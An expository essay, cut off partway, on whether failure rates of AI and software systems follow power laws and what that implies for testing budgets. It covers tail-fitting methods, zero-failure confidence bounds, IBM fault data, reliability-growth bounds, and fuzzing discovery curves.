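# Whether failure rates of deployed AI follow power laws, and what that does to testing budgets

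## What a power law of failures means, and how trials bound a failure rate

An AI system in public use, such as a driverless taxi or a chatbot, can fail in many ways. Some failures show up in the first days of testing, while others occur once in millions of uses, and the public may encounter these before testers do. One hypothesis is that the rates of the different failures follow a power law, a statistical pattern that researchers have also reported in the populations of cities, the intensities of earthquakes and the sizes of power cuts. If the hypothesis is right, testing quickly eliminates the common failures but leaves many rare ones whose combined rate still matters, which makes assurance more expensive than early results suggest. The evidence comes from fields ranging from mainframe software to taxi crashes and jailbreaks (attempts to make a language model break its own rules).

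A *trial* is one independent use of the system under test, such as a mile driven, an input to a program, or a query to a language model. A car's camera takes 20 to 30 frames a second, and neighbouring frames show nearly the same street, so a thousand frames amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) therefore count one frame for every one to ten metres driven, since little of the correlation is probably left after ten metres.

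A *failure mode* is one way of failing, such as overlooking a stop sign half hidden by a branch. Its *failure rate*, λ, is the probability per trial that it occurs. The whole system's failure rate, p, is very nearly the sum of all the λs as long as failures are rare and seldom coincide. The assessor decides what counts as a failure. In work on self-driving cars, it may be a crash, a near miss or a moment when the human driver takes over, as Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

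The remaining terms describe how a quantity varies, and in particular its tail, the part of the distribution that covers extreme values. Under an exponential distribution, each further step of a fixed size cuts the remaining probability by the same factor. Under a *power law* each further multiplication does so: if doubling x halves the chance of exceeding it, doubling x again halves the chance again, however large x already is. A *log-normal distribution* is one whose logarithm has the familiar bell shape. A distribution has a *heavy tail* when its extreme values are far more likely than under an exponential one, and the log-normal and the power law both qualify. The table shows the chance of exceeding various multiples of the median for one example of each. (The log-normal here has a standard deviation of 2 in its natural logarithm; under the power law, the chance of exceeding x falls as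 1/x.)

| Multiple of the median | Exponential | Log-normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 20 |
| 100 | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 94 | 1 in 200 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10^301 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10,000 | practically nil | 1 in 485,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | practically nil | 1 in 400 billion | 1 in 2 million |

The log-normal and the power law stay within a factor of about 2.5 of each other between 10 and 1,000 times the median, but they differ by a factor of 200,000 at a million times the median. Someone whose data stop at 1,000 times the median could hardly tell the two apart, but would get very different forecasts from them beyond that point.

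### Five quantities with possible heavy tails

Reports of heavy tails in AI and software failures concern at least five different quantities, which are easy to confuse.

The power-law hypothesis is that the density of failure modes at rate λ is proportional to λ^−(1+a), where a is the rate exponent. If a is 0.5, then for every failure mode with a rate around one in a thousand there are about 32 with a rate around one in a million, and those 32 together contribute only 3% as much to the total failure rate p as the common one. If a is 0.9, there are about 500 rare ones for each common one, and together they contribute half as much. A larger a therefore means that more of the total rate comes from rare failure modes, which testing has trouble finding.

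Engineers more often have a record of how failures per hour or per mile decline as testing and repair go on. A power-law spread of rates can produce a slow, power-law decline, but only if the engineers remove each failure mode when they see it and nothing else changes. Easier routes, a more tolerant definition of failure or a large software release can also change the shape of the curve. Statisticians use software reliability growth models to extrapolate such records. Zhao and colleagues warn that these models cannot be trusted in advance, least of all for very reliable software, and that even a model that generally predicts a system's failures well is sometimes badly wrong.

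A separate power law can appear when many harmful prompts are each tried repeatedly. If a prompt breaks through a model's safeguards with probability q on each attempt, the chance that it is still unbroken after N independent attempts is (1−q)^N, which falls exponentially. Yet researchers who averaged over many prompts found a power-law decline. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. A prompt with q = 0.01 has about a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand attempts, while one with q = 0.0001 has a 90% chance, so after many attempts the average depends almost entirely on the prompts that are hardest to break. They proved that the unbroken share falls as N^−s, for a survival exponent s, when the density of prompts near q = 0 behaves like q^(s−1), and that under mild conditions no other behavior near zero produces this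 decline. An excess of prompts that hardly ever break helps the defender, unlike an excess of rare failure modes, which makes testing harder.

Insurers worry about the harm per failure. The chance that one failure does more than x harm may fall as x^−b, where b is the harm tail index and a smaller b means a heavier tail. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort cyber-insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found about 150 events that had each hit at least two organisations. It used the weighted number of victims as a proxy for economic loss and found that an event ten times larger was five to seven times less likely, which corresponds to a b of roughly 0.7 to 0.85. When b is below 1, a power law with no upper limit has no finite mean, so the average of past losses is a poor guide to future ones.

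Failures can also cluster in time. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of outages at AI and cloud services, merged 8,189 raw reports into 5,868 distinct incidents. Thirty-five of the raw reports were hourly tickets that Moonshot opened for its Kimi service during a single outage on 10 July 2026. Counting each ticket as a separate failure would create a false burst. Real bursts also occur, when one bad update or overloaded data centre causes many failures, and they undermine the assumption that trials are independent.

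Evidence for a heavy tail in one of these quantities is not evidence for a heavy tail in another. A car with a single failure mode, such as a brake that occasionally does not respond, has no spread of failure rates, but the harm may range from a dented bumper to a pile-up. A chatbot may have thousands of failure modes that differ a millionfold in rate but all produce the same harmless wrong answer.

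### Testing a power-law claim

A power law has a density proportional to x^−α. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope −α, and the traditional test, which goes back to Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth in the nineteenth century, was to plot a histogram on logarithmic axes and look for one. (The chance of exceeding x also gives a straight line, with a slope shallower by one. In an example in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a density exponent of 2.5 goes with a cumulative exponent of 1.5. The harm tail index b is the cumulative kind, so b = α − 1.)

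A straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence for a power law because many other curves look straight over a limited range. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* demonstrates this with 10,000 random numbers from a log-normal distribution, which is not a power law. The 5,112 numbers above 1 span more than a factor of 10,000, and a straight line through them on logarithmic axes still accounts for 96.2% of the variance. The same work also examines real data, the number of links that political blogs receive from one another. There the straight line accounted for 89.8% of the variance, but the log-normal fit better by 1,263 in log-likelihood. A difference of 10 would already make the data 22,000 times more probable under one curve than under the other.

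The slope of the line is unreliable too. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, the standard reference on the subject, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with α = 2.5 and fitted a line to the histogram. The fit gave α = 1.5, with a stated error of only 0.1. In *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, Goldstein, Morris and Yen ran a similar experiment and also found line-fitting unreliable.

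Both groups recommend maximum likelihood instead, which means choosing the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. For n continuous values above a lower cutoff x_min, the estimate is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min),

with a standard error of about (α − 1)/√n. The matching formula for whole numbers recovered 2.49 from the data that had misled the straight line. With α = 2.5, fifty values give a standard error of 0.21 and ten thousand give 0.015.

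The cutoff is necessary because real data seldom follow a power law down to the smallest values. Setting it too low distorts the exponent by including values that do not follow the power law, and setting it too high discards usable data. Clauset and colleagues try every candidate cutoff, fit the exponent above it, and measure the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fitted power law (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). They keep the cutoff with the smallest gap. In their tests, this worked well with about a thousand or more values above the cutoff.

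The best-fitting power law may still fit the data badly. The next step is to generate about 2,500 artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit each one in the same way, and record how often the gap between data and fit is larger than it was for the real data. That fraction is the p-value (unrelated to the failure rate p). If it is 0.1 or less, Clauset and colleagues reject the power law. A higher value means only that the test doesn't reject the power law, and it may not reject other curves either. The last step therefore compares the likelihood of the data under the power law with their likelihood under an alternative such as the log-normal, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

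They applied these tests to 24 data sets that had been described as power laws. None both passed as a power law and ruled out the log-normal. Seven failed outright, including earthquakes, forest fires and personal wealth. The comparison ruled out the log-normal only for the sizes of web downloads, where the power law had already failed its own test. They found the power law truly convincing only for the word frequencies in *Moby Dick*, and even there the comparison with the log-normal was undecided.

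Whether a test can tell a power law from other distributions depends largely on the amount of data. In the paper's simulations, samples of about a hundred values from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution all passed as power laws. Henderson and colleagues applied the same procedure to the cyber losses above and report that a power law is plausible, but with some 150 events, passing is weak evidence for one. They forecast an event a hundred times as large as the largest of 2020–2024 about once every 206 years. Events of that size fall in the range where the columns of the table above diverge.

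*Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) gives a rule of thumb that a power law should appear as a straight line over at least two to three orders of magnitude on both logarithmic axes, and that any departure at either end should be explicable. People tend to forget the requirement on the vertical axis. Following a probability down by a factor of a thousand takes several thousand observations in the tail, because with fewer, the last stretch of the curve rests on two or three points. Studies of AI can fall well short of this standard. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and inferred power-law behaviour from a roughly straight tail on logarithmic axes. Their largest incident has 151 reports, so incident sizes span barely more than two orders of magnitude. These sizes also measure press coverage, which may or may not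 track harm.

Even a large sample may not support a power law. *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed* (2026) fitted the amounts held in individual Bitcoin outputs, with 45,780 values above the lower limit in one snapshot, and rejected the power law. It also rejected the log-normal and a power law with an exponential cutoff, even with a lower limit chosen to suit each. The tail is heavy, but none of the usual formulas describes it. The choice of lower limit can also change the result. *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026) tested the distances that 200 people travelled. With a lower limit of 0.25 km, the log-normal was favoured for 72% of them. At 1 km it was favoured for only 30.5%, and the share with no clear result rose from 17.5% to 48.5%.

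### Bounding a failure rate by counting trials

Measuring the shape of a tail takes thousands of failures. Setting a limit on the overall failure rate p can take none. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of n trials without a failure is (1−p)^n. Set this equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

(1−p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1−p) ≈ 3.0/p.

About 3/p trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below p. This *zero-failure rule* is an approximation that works because ln(1−p) is very close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is −2.996. For p = one in a million, the exact figure is 2,995,731 trials, or about three million. The 95% confidence refers to the test procedure, since a system that fails once in a million trials or more often would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular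 system is safe also depends on what one believed about it beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

Gottschalk and colleagues apply the rule to driving. In 2019, Germany had 4.0 road deaths per billion kilometres, or one per 250 million. An automated car would have to cover 750 million kilometres without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. At 99.99% confidence, the multiplier rises from 3 to 9.2, and the distance to 2.3 billion kilometres.

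A test with a failure still bounds the failure rate, but the bound is higher. If μ = np is the expected number of failures in n trials at failure rate p, the chance of seeing at most one failure is e^−μ(1 + μ), which drops to 0.05 at μ = 4.74. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 4.74/n after one failure, and it is 6.30/n after two. The Particle Data Group (2026), which publishes reference tables for physicists, lists these values along with those for up to ten events. One failure in three million trials gives a bound of 1.58 in a million. To bring the bound down to one in a million with a single failure, the tester has to plan for 4.74 million trials from the start. A tester who plans for three million and extends the test to 4.74 million only after a failure gives the system two chances to pass. A system with a true failure rate of one in a million would then pass about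 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### Finding failures and demonstrating their absence

The arithmetic holds only if nobody changes the system during the test, and this condition separates two kinds of testing. In *find-and-fix testing*, engineers look for failure modes so that they can remove them. In *demonstration testing*, they run the unchanged system to show, with stated confidence, that its failure rate is below a limit. Zhao and colleagues use the older terms for these, debug testing and acceptance testing.

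Trials meant to demonstrate a failure rate have to present each kind of situation as often as it will occur in service. Software engineers call this distribution of inputs the operational profile. A tester who is looking for faults to fix can ignore it and test a car only on glare, ice and jaywalkers. But the resulting failure count is a poor basis for estimating p unless the tester knows how often each situation arises on the road and weights the results accordingly.

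The number of faults found is also a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues contrast a fault that causes a failure once in 5 years of operation with one that does so once in 5,000 years. Removing one 5-year fault lowers the failure rate as much as removing a thousand 5,000-year faults. Random trials from the operational profile tend to find the frequent faults first. Tests aimed at difficult scenarios can find faults that random trials would take a very long time to reach, but some of those faults hardly matter in service. Which approach makes a system safer sooner depends on the system, and Zhao and colleagues find that neither is better in general.

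Strictly speaking, each repair also produces a new system, so the old version's failure-free trials count towards the zero-failure rule for the new one only if we assume the repair broke nothing.

Under the zero-failure rule, it takes three million trials without a failure to bound the failure rate below one in a million, whether the risk comes from one failure mode or a thousand. But how the risk is spread across failure modes matters a great deal for find-and-fix testing. If a single mode accounts for a failure rate of one in a million, one successful repair removes all of the risk. When the same rate comes from a thousand modes at one in a billion each, the first failure takes just as long to appear, and repairing it removes only a thousandth of the risk.

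## IBM mainframe software: faults whose rates differ by orders of magnitude

The first large body of data on how a system's failure rate divides among its failure modes came from IBM mainframes. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM asked which fixes its customers should bother to install. Each failure mode in his data was a fault, a mistake in the code. He examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years and traced each to its origin, according to *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990). He assumed that each fault causes failures at random, at its own rate, and sorted the faults into eight classes by mean time to failure, the average length of use between failures from the same fault. The table gives the averages for the nine products.

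| Mean time to failure (years of use) | Share of faults | Share of the failures a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A 5,000-year fault can be observed because many customers run the same product. With a thousand customers, it causes a failure somewhere about once every five years. The last column shows each class's share of failures, calculated by multiplying its share of the faults by its failure rate and scaling the results to add up to 100%. The two classes with the lowest failure rates account for 61.6% of the fixes but only 2.9% of the failures, while the two with the highest account for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures.

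In each of the nine products, between 31.2% and 34.3% of the faults were in the rarest class. That is close agreement for a group that included an operating system, a compiler and a database, and some of it may come from the model that Adams used to estimate the rates.

Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance comes from a small number of high-rate faults, which turn up early in a product's life. Once a product has seen hundreds of months of use, a typical customer is better off ignoring most new fixes and repairing a fault only after it has caused trouble. For example, a fault that causes one failure every 5,000 years on average will cause an average of 0.002 failures for a customer who runs the product for another ten years. If more than one fix in 500 causes a failure of its own, installing the fix for that fault does more harm than good.

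### Debugging the same program fifty times

Debugging a program once yields only one waiting time per fault, which is too little to estimate the fault's rate well. So for *Software reliability* (1982), a study done for NASA, Nagel and Skrivan debugged the same program many times. They fed it random inputs until it gave a wrong answer, recorded how many inputs that had taken, repaired the fault and carried on. When they reached a stopping point, they put all the original faults back and started again with new random inputs. They checked the program's answers against those of an established program for the same task.

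Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984), in *Software Reliability*, extended the experiment from six programs to twelve, with fifty runs for each. The rates of individual faults turned out to differ enormously. In one program from the first study, the commonest of ten faults struck on 82% of trials and the rarest on about 1.7 in 100,000, a ratio of some 47,000. (The two rarest faults each appeared in only one of the fifty runs, so their rates are rough guesses.)

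The other main finding was that each repair divided the program's failure rate by roughly the same factor, so the logarithm of the rate fell almost linearly with the number of faults corrected. One program's failure rate fell from 0.70 per trial to 0.00033 after seven repairs, an average factor of three per repair. The steps were uneven, since the second repair cut the rate tenfold and the third by a factor of only 1.6.

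Shape of Code's *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (2018) lists two further replications by other researchers, which is rare in software engineering. One NASA replication, *An experiment in software reliability*, used radar-tracking software and again found an approximately log-linear pattern and very different rates for individual faults. Engineers at Siemens saw the same pattern in older telecommunications projects. Wagner and Fischer, in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016), built a forecasting model on this pattern and compared it with four established models. Their model did respectably on every project, but at least one of the established models did better on each.

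The pattern has exceptions, because a small program can run out of faults. Nagel and colleagues gave two programmers a fourth problem, which was easy. Each program had a single detectable fault. After that fault was repaired, one program ran for 25,000 trials and the other for 22,000 without another failure. If each repair had only divided the failure rate by three, the next failure should have come within about a hundred trials.

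Code written by AI also passes early tests and then fails in a few recurring ways. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write many versions of a missile-defence program, and 48 versions passed a screening test of 200 random cases. On a million further cases, these versions failed an average of 387 times each, and a few types of fault caused most of the failures. Ron and colleagues did not repair the programs and retest them, so their counts provide little evidence about the rarer faults that the common ones may have masked.

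### Why failure rates fall as k/t

The log-linear pattern implies a particular distribution of rates. Suppose that each repair divides the program's failure rate by a factor r, and that testing finds the faults roughly in order, commonest first. Each repair then removes 1/r as much failure rate as the one before it, so the rates of the faults themselves form a geometric sequence: λ, λ/r, λ/r² and so on. On a logarithmic axis they are evenly spaced, ln r apart. An interval of width d(ln λ) therefore contains d(ln λ)/ln r faults, and because d(ln λ) = dλ/λ, the density of faults at rate λ is

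ρ(λ) = k/λ, where k = 1/ln r.

This is the power-law hypothesis with a rate exponent a of zero. With r = 3, k is 0.91.

Engineers had found that when large systems are tested, the chance of failure on the t-th trial falls only as k/t. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) sets out to explain why the decline is so slow. A single fault with rate λ escapes t independent trials with probability (1−λ)^t, or very nearly e^(−λt), so the risk from any one fault should fall exponentially.

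The two facts fit together once we add up the faults. After t trials, a fault with rate λ contributes λ if it is still there and nothing if it has been repaired, so its expected contribution is λe^(−λt). With a density of k/λ, the expected failure rate of the whole program is

∫ λ · (k/λ) · e^(−λt) dλ = k ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = k/t.

Faults that cause failures less often are more numerous, but each adds less to the overall failure rate, and the two effects cancel exactly. The mean time to failure is then t/k, so it grows only in proportion to the testing already done.

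A small example shows where the remaining risk sits. Take a program with seven faults, whose rates are one in ten, one in a hundred, and so on down to one in ten million. The expected failure rate is 470 in a million after 1,000 trials, 47 in a million after 10,000 and 4.7 in a million after 100,000. At each of these points, 78% of the risk comes from the one fault whose rate is 1/t. Testing has almost certainly caught the faults ten times as common, and those ten times as rare contribute little. (Fuzzing campaigns, which bombard programs with random inputs, run into a similar slowdown.)

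The first step, that each fault causes failures at random and at a constant rate, has some experimental support. Nagel and Skrivan found that the gaps between failures were very nearly exponentially distributed, as the assumption requires. Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) checked the gaps in one of the AI-written missile-defence programs and found a slight but statistically significant departure from an exponential distribution. The gaps were described by a mixture in which 10% of the inputs failed once in 482 on average and the other 90% once in 2,735.

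Brady and colleagues wanted a more general result that did not start by assuming a density of k/λ. They reasoned that faults disappear at the rate testing finds them, so if the program starts with N₀ faults, testing can remove at most N₀. The expected failure rate E never rises, so t trials at its current value would find no more faults than the t trials already done. E is therefore at most N₀/t. They then argued that Et stays close to a constant k as long as t is much larger than N₀ and much smaller than W₀, the number of different input states the program can process. Most real testing falls between these limits, because testers run more trials than there are faults, and even a program that reads just two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs.

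The ceiling on E is sound, but it does not imply that Et stays constant. For a program with a thousand faults, each with a rate of one in a million, Et is about 10 after 10,000 trials, 368 after a million and 0.5 after ten million, although all three points can lie well inside the permitted range. E follows k/t only if the faults are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of the rate, and they need not be in a large program. A steeper density, with more of the risk in rare faults, would make E decline more slowly than 1/t.

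### A worst case for N faults

A tester who doesn't know how the rates are distributed can still calculate a worst case. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, asked which failure rate would make a fault most troublesome after t trials. A common fault has probably gone by then, and a very rare one hardly matters. Differentiating the expected contribution λe^(−λt) with respect to λ gives

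e^(−λt)(1 − λt) = 0, so λ = 1/t.

At that rate the contribution is 1/(et), where e is 2.718. No fault can contribute more, whatever its rate, so N faults together contribute at most

N/(et).

If a program starts with N = 100 faults and testers run t = 1,000,000 trials, repairing each fault as it appears, its expected failure rate is at most N/(et) = 100/(2.718 × 1,000,000), or about 37 in a million. Bringing the bound down to one in a million takes 36.8 million trials. The zero-failure rule requires only three million trials and no estimate of N, but the program must stay unchanged and never fail during those trials. N/(et) limits the average failure rate over all the ways the testing could have gone, and doesn't provide the 95% confidence that the zero-failure rule does.

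The bound is usually pessimistic because it equals the expected failure rate only if every fault has a rate of exactly 1/t, which can be true for only one value of t. In the seven-fault example above, the bound after 1,000 trials is 5.5 times the actual expected failure rate. The harder problem is that N is unknown. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) applied the bound to the field record of a commercial teleswitch, taking N to be 50% more than the number of faults already found.

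The derivation also assumes that engineers notice and repair every fault at its first failure, and that a repair has no effect on other faults. Repairs at IBM were less reliable. Brady and colleagues cite a correction from Adams's paper in which each failure leads to the removal of only 0.85 of a fault on average. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most failures to earlier attempts to fix something else. Both findings can be true if repairs mostly introduce faults that cause frequent failures.

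If 15% of repairs leave the fault in place, the bound rises to N/(0.85et), a tolerable increase of 18%. A repair that introduces a new fault is worse, because the million trials run before the repair provide no evidence about the new fault's rate. Bishop describes the result as a saw-tooth pattern, in which the failure rate drops and then jumps up again.

The bound also holds only if the pattern of use stays the same, because a fault's rate depends on how often users reach the faulty code. Nagel and colleagues tested this by rerunning two of their programs with a different mix of inputs. In one, a fault that had occurred in about 1% of trials did not appear. In the other, a fault's rate fell from 8.1% to 1.3%. The programs' overall failure rates changed less, because the changes in individual faults' rates partly averaged out.

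Averaging does not help much when testing has neglected part of the code. Bishop describes a program with a common root and two branches of equal length. If 99% of the tests take one branch and users then split evenly between the two, the neglected branch runs fifty times as often as it did in testing, and the bound for the whole program becomes 17 times as high. If testers had split their tests evenly, no change in users' preference would have raised the bound. The teleswitch's recorded reliability dropped suddenly after about 0.1 years of use, which Bishop thinks may mark the move from field trials to full service. Brady and colleagues had seen something similar in their own work when one team passed its "tested" software to another, and the second team often found important faults quite quickly.

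### The shape of the IBM distribution

Brady and colleagues considered Adams's data good support for their theory. They read the tables as showing a density near λ^−1.5 at high rates and near λ^−1 at low ones, over several orders of magnitude. They argued that Adams had misread his own tables, which give the number of faults per logarithmic interval, λρ(λ), rather than the density, ρ(λ).

The averages in the table above don't fit a strict power law, which has only one exponent. Each class has a failure rate √10, or about 3.2, times that of the class before it, so under a strict power law the share of faults would shrink by the same factor at every step. But the second class is 84% as large as the first, the third is 66% as large as the second, and the ratio falls to 40% by the last two steps. In terms of local exponents, the density steepens from about λ^−1.15 among the rarest faults to λ^−1.8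 among the most common. The smallest classes contain so few faults that the last exponents are imprecise, but the steepening runs through the whole table. The data still support a very wide spread of rates, with a density close to k/λ among the rarest faults.

A log-normal distribution would produce this kind of steady steepening. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) report that Mullen had found a log-normal to fit Adams's data better than the power law Adams used. For five IBM products, Mullen's fits gave standard deviations between 2.56 and 3.51 in the natural logarithm of the rate. The steepening in the table corresponds to about 3.3, which is within that range. With a standard deviation of 3, the middle 95% of faults differ in rate by a factor of up to 130,000. Knowing that the distribution is log-normal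 would tighten the worst-case bound by a factor of 2.8 in this case.

Software plausibly behaves this way because a program reaches deeply nested code only if a series of branches all go the right way. The chance of reaching that code is therefore a product of many probabilities, and products of many independent factors tend towards a log-normal distribution. Bishop and Bloomfield tested the idea on a program of more than 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency. The rates at which its blocks of code ran were close to log-normal overall, but could deviate markedly in the tails, and the lower tail is the one that matters for rare faults.

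The two shapes would lead to different forecasts for long testing. A log-normal has a peak on a logarithmic scale of failure rates, and faults become scarcer at rates below it, so a program tested for long enough would start to improve faster than k/t. In Adams's table, the class of faults with the lowest failure rate is still the largest. A log-normal that matched the averages would peak at a mean time to failure of well over 10,000 years, and hardly any faults that rare had yet caused a failure for a customer to report.

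## Fuzzing campaigns: each new bug costs more than the last

A fuzzer can produce failures in an afternoon, whereas IBM's customers took years to report the ones Adams analysed. It feeds a program random or randomly altered inputs, often more than a thousand a second, and records which ones crash it. Google has fuzzed its own and other people's software on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that by 2020 this had uncovered about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects.

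Fuzzing gives unusually clean discovery curves. Each input is one trial, so the fuzzer can count trials exactly. No one has to judge whether a crash is a failure, the program stays the same throughout, and the tester can restart from scratch as often as the budget allows. But the failure rates are per fuzzed input, and people rarely open a photograph with randomly scrambled bytes, so these rates are a poor guide to how often users will meet a bug. Fuzzers also tend to miss failures that don't cause a crash, such as a wrong answer.

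### More machines, few new bugs

Böhme and Falk fuzzed almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total, to learn how many more bugs a tester finds with more machines. They simulated the larger fleets rather than running them. They simulated 64 machines, for example, by dividing every time stamp in one machine's record by 64, which assumes that the machines share their progress instantly and without overhead. Their curves for more machines therefore measure the effect of running one machine for longer.

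In fuzzing campaigns on 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability, every doubling of the number of machines raised the number of additional vulnerabilities found by a roughly constant amount. A straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines accounted for 98.6% of the variance (R²) in one-minute campaigns and 97.3% in eight-minute ones. For crashes in 263 other programs, the figure was 98.8%. If a company multiplies its machines by 100, finds five new critical bugs and fixes them, this pattern implies that an attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase to find the next five.

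With 512 machines, the fuzzer would take less than a minute to find again the known bugs that one machine had found in 5 hours 55 minutes. No other result was possible, because the rescaling divides the one-machine time by 512, which gives 42 seconds.

The slow growth in new bugs was observed across a collection of programs. The fuzzer in these tests stopped at the first crash, so each program contributed at most one bug per run. The curves therefore show how much the first bug's rate varies from program to program. The rates of the many bugs inside one program could be distributed differently.

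Böhme and Falk ran another fuzzer on six individual programs and measured how much new behaviour it reached. The number of new inputs worth keeping grew in a straight line for three programs and more slowly for the others. On Wireshark, a network analyser, 64 machines covered no more code than eight. On libxml2, which reads a common file format, coverage rose unexpectedly late in the campaign, and a three-month run showed two straight stretches.

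### What a logarithmic curve says about the rates

A logarithmic curve is what a rate exponent a of zero predicts. With a density of failure modes k/λ, the chance that trial t finds a new bug is k/t, the law that engineers had already seen in large systems. Adding this up between trial t₁ and trial t₂ gives

number of new bugs = k ln(t₂/t₁).

Each doubling of the trials then yields the same number of new bugs, k ln 2, because the bugs' rates are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis.

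When a is above zero, the chance of a new bug falls only as t^(a−1), and the total number found grows as t^a. The table shows a campaign that has found ten bugs so far. For a = 0 it uses k = 0.91, the value for a program whose failure rate falls to a third with each repair.

| Length of campaign | a = 0 | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 times as long | 12 | 20 | 32 |
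| 100 times as long | 14 | 40 | 100 |
| 1,000 times as long | 16 | 79 | 316 |

Böhme and Falk ran a simulation with rates spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, which amounts to assuming a = 0. With a thousand bugs the simulated curve was straight, like the real ones, and they concluded that real bugs follow a power law. The resemblance doesn't settle the value of a. If the number of bugs grew as t^0.3, a straight line fitted in the same way would have an R² of about 99% over an eightfold range and 98% over a 32-fold range, close to the 98.8% and 97.3% reported for those ranges. Only the one-minute campaigns, which cover a 256-fold range, are evidence for a smaller a. Their R² was 98.6%, whereas growth as t^0.3 would have given about 95%.

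In 2016, researchers came closer to measuring the rates of individual bugs. They used a black-box fuzzer, the simplest kind, which flips random bits in a sample file and doesn't use the results to guide later tests. In 60,000 runs on Linux programs that read video, sound, images and documents, they traced 4,000 crashes to 363 bugs. In each of the six programs with more than 20 bugs, a few bugs caused most of the crashes. The researchers assumed that the probability of the i-th most common outcome falls as i^−α (counting "no crash" as the most common) and estimated α at 2.21 for the video tool ffmpeg and 3.53 for the image tool jpegtran. Under this assumption, the number of bugs with a rate above λ scales as λ^(−1/α), so a is 1/α, or 0.45 for ffmpeg and 0.28 for jpegtran.

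The researchers could not run a standard goodness-of-fit test, because the twentieth most common bug in the record might be the hundredth most common in the program. Instead, they chose α so that a simulated campaign found as many bugs as the real one, then compared the curves of bugs found over the two campaigns. The curves agreed well for five programs and badly for the sixth, autotrace. This is modest support for a power law, since the method makes the end points agree and the researchers did not try a log-normal. They also found no sign that rare bugs are less dangerous. The correlation between rarity and ease of exploitation was statistically significant in only one of the six programs, where rarer bugs were easier to exploit.

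Companies also pay outsiders to find bugs. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 of these bug bounty programmes on HackerOne. After an early rush, the rate of discovery fell roughly as t^−0.4, with an R² of 79%. If the outsiders had made the same number of trials every week, the total would have grown as t^0.6, giving a = 0.6. But their effort changed as researchers moved to newly launched programmes. In the simplest regression, each launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to every existing programme. Departures make the decline steeper than the spread of rates alone would, while newcomers with different skills make it shallower. The t^−0.4 decline is also an average over very different programmes. Twitter's received reports at a nearly constant rate, and VKontakte's peaked months after its launch. An exponent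 measured in calendar time is therefore a poor estimate of a.

### Estimating the chance of something new

A tester who no longer finds bugs has to decide when to end the search. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme describes meeting a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme set neither a minimum amount of fuzzing nor an acceptable residual risk, and individual researchers decided when to stop mostly from experience.

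Alan Turing worked out a better basis for the decision while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimator* of the discovery probability, the chance that the next trial shows something new, is

f₁/n,

where n is the number of trials and f₁ is the number of things seen exactly once. To see why it works, suppose the trials are independent, so that any of them could equally well have come last. The last trial showed something new exactly when the thing it showed appears only once in the whole record. A fraction f₁/n of the trials meet this condition.

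Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimator to fuzzing by borrowing from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to an unrecorded species. A fuzzer samples inputs, and a "species" can be a crash, a path through the code or any other behaviour that the tester can tell apart. Böhme's example is a week-long campaign against libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library:

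- After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated discovery probability was 447/63,600,000, or about 7 in a million, which means one new path every 142,000 inputs.
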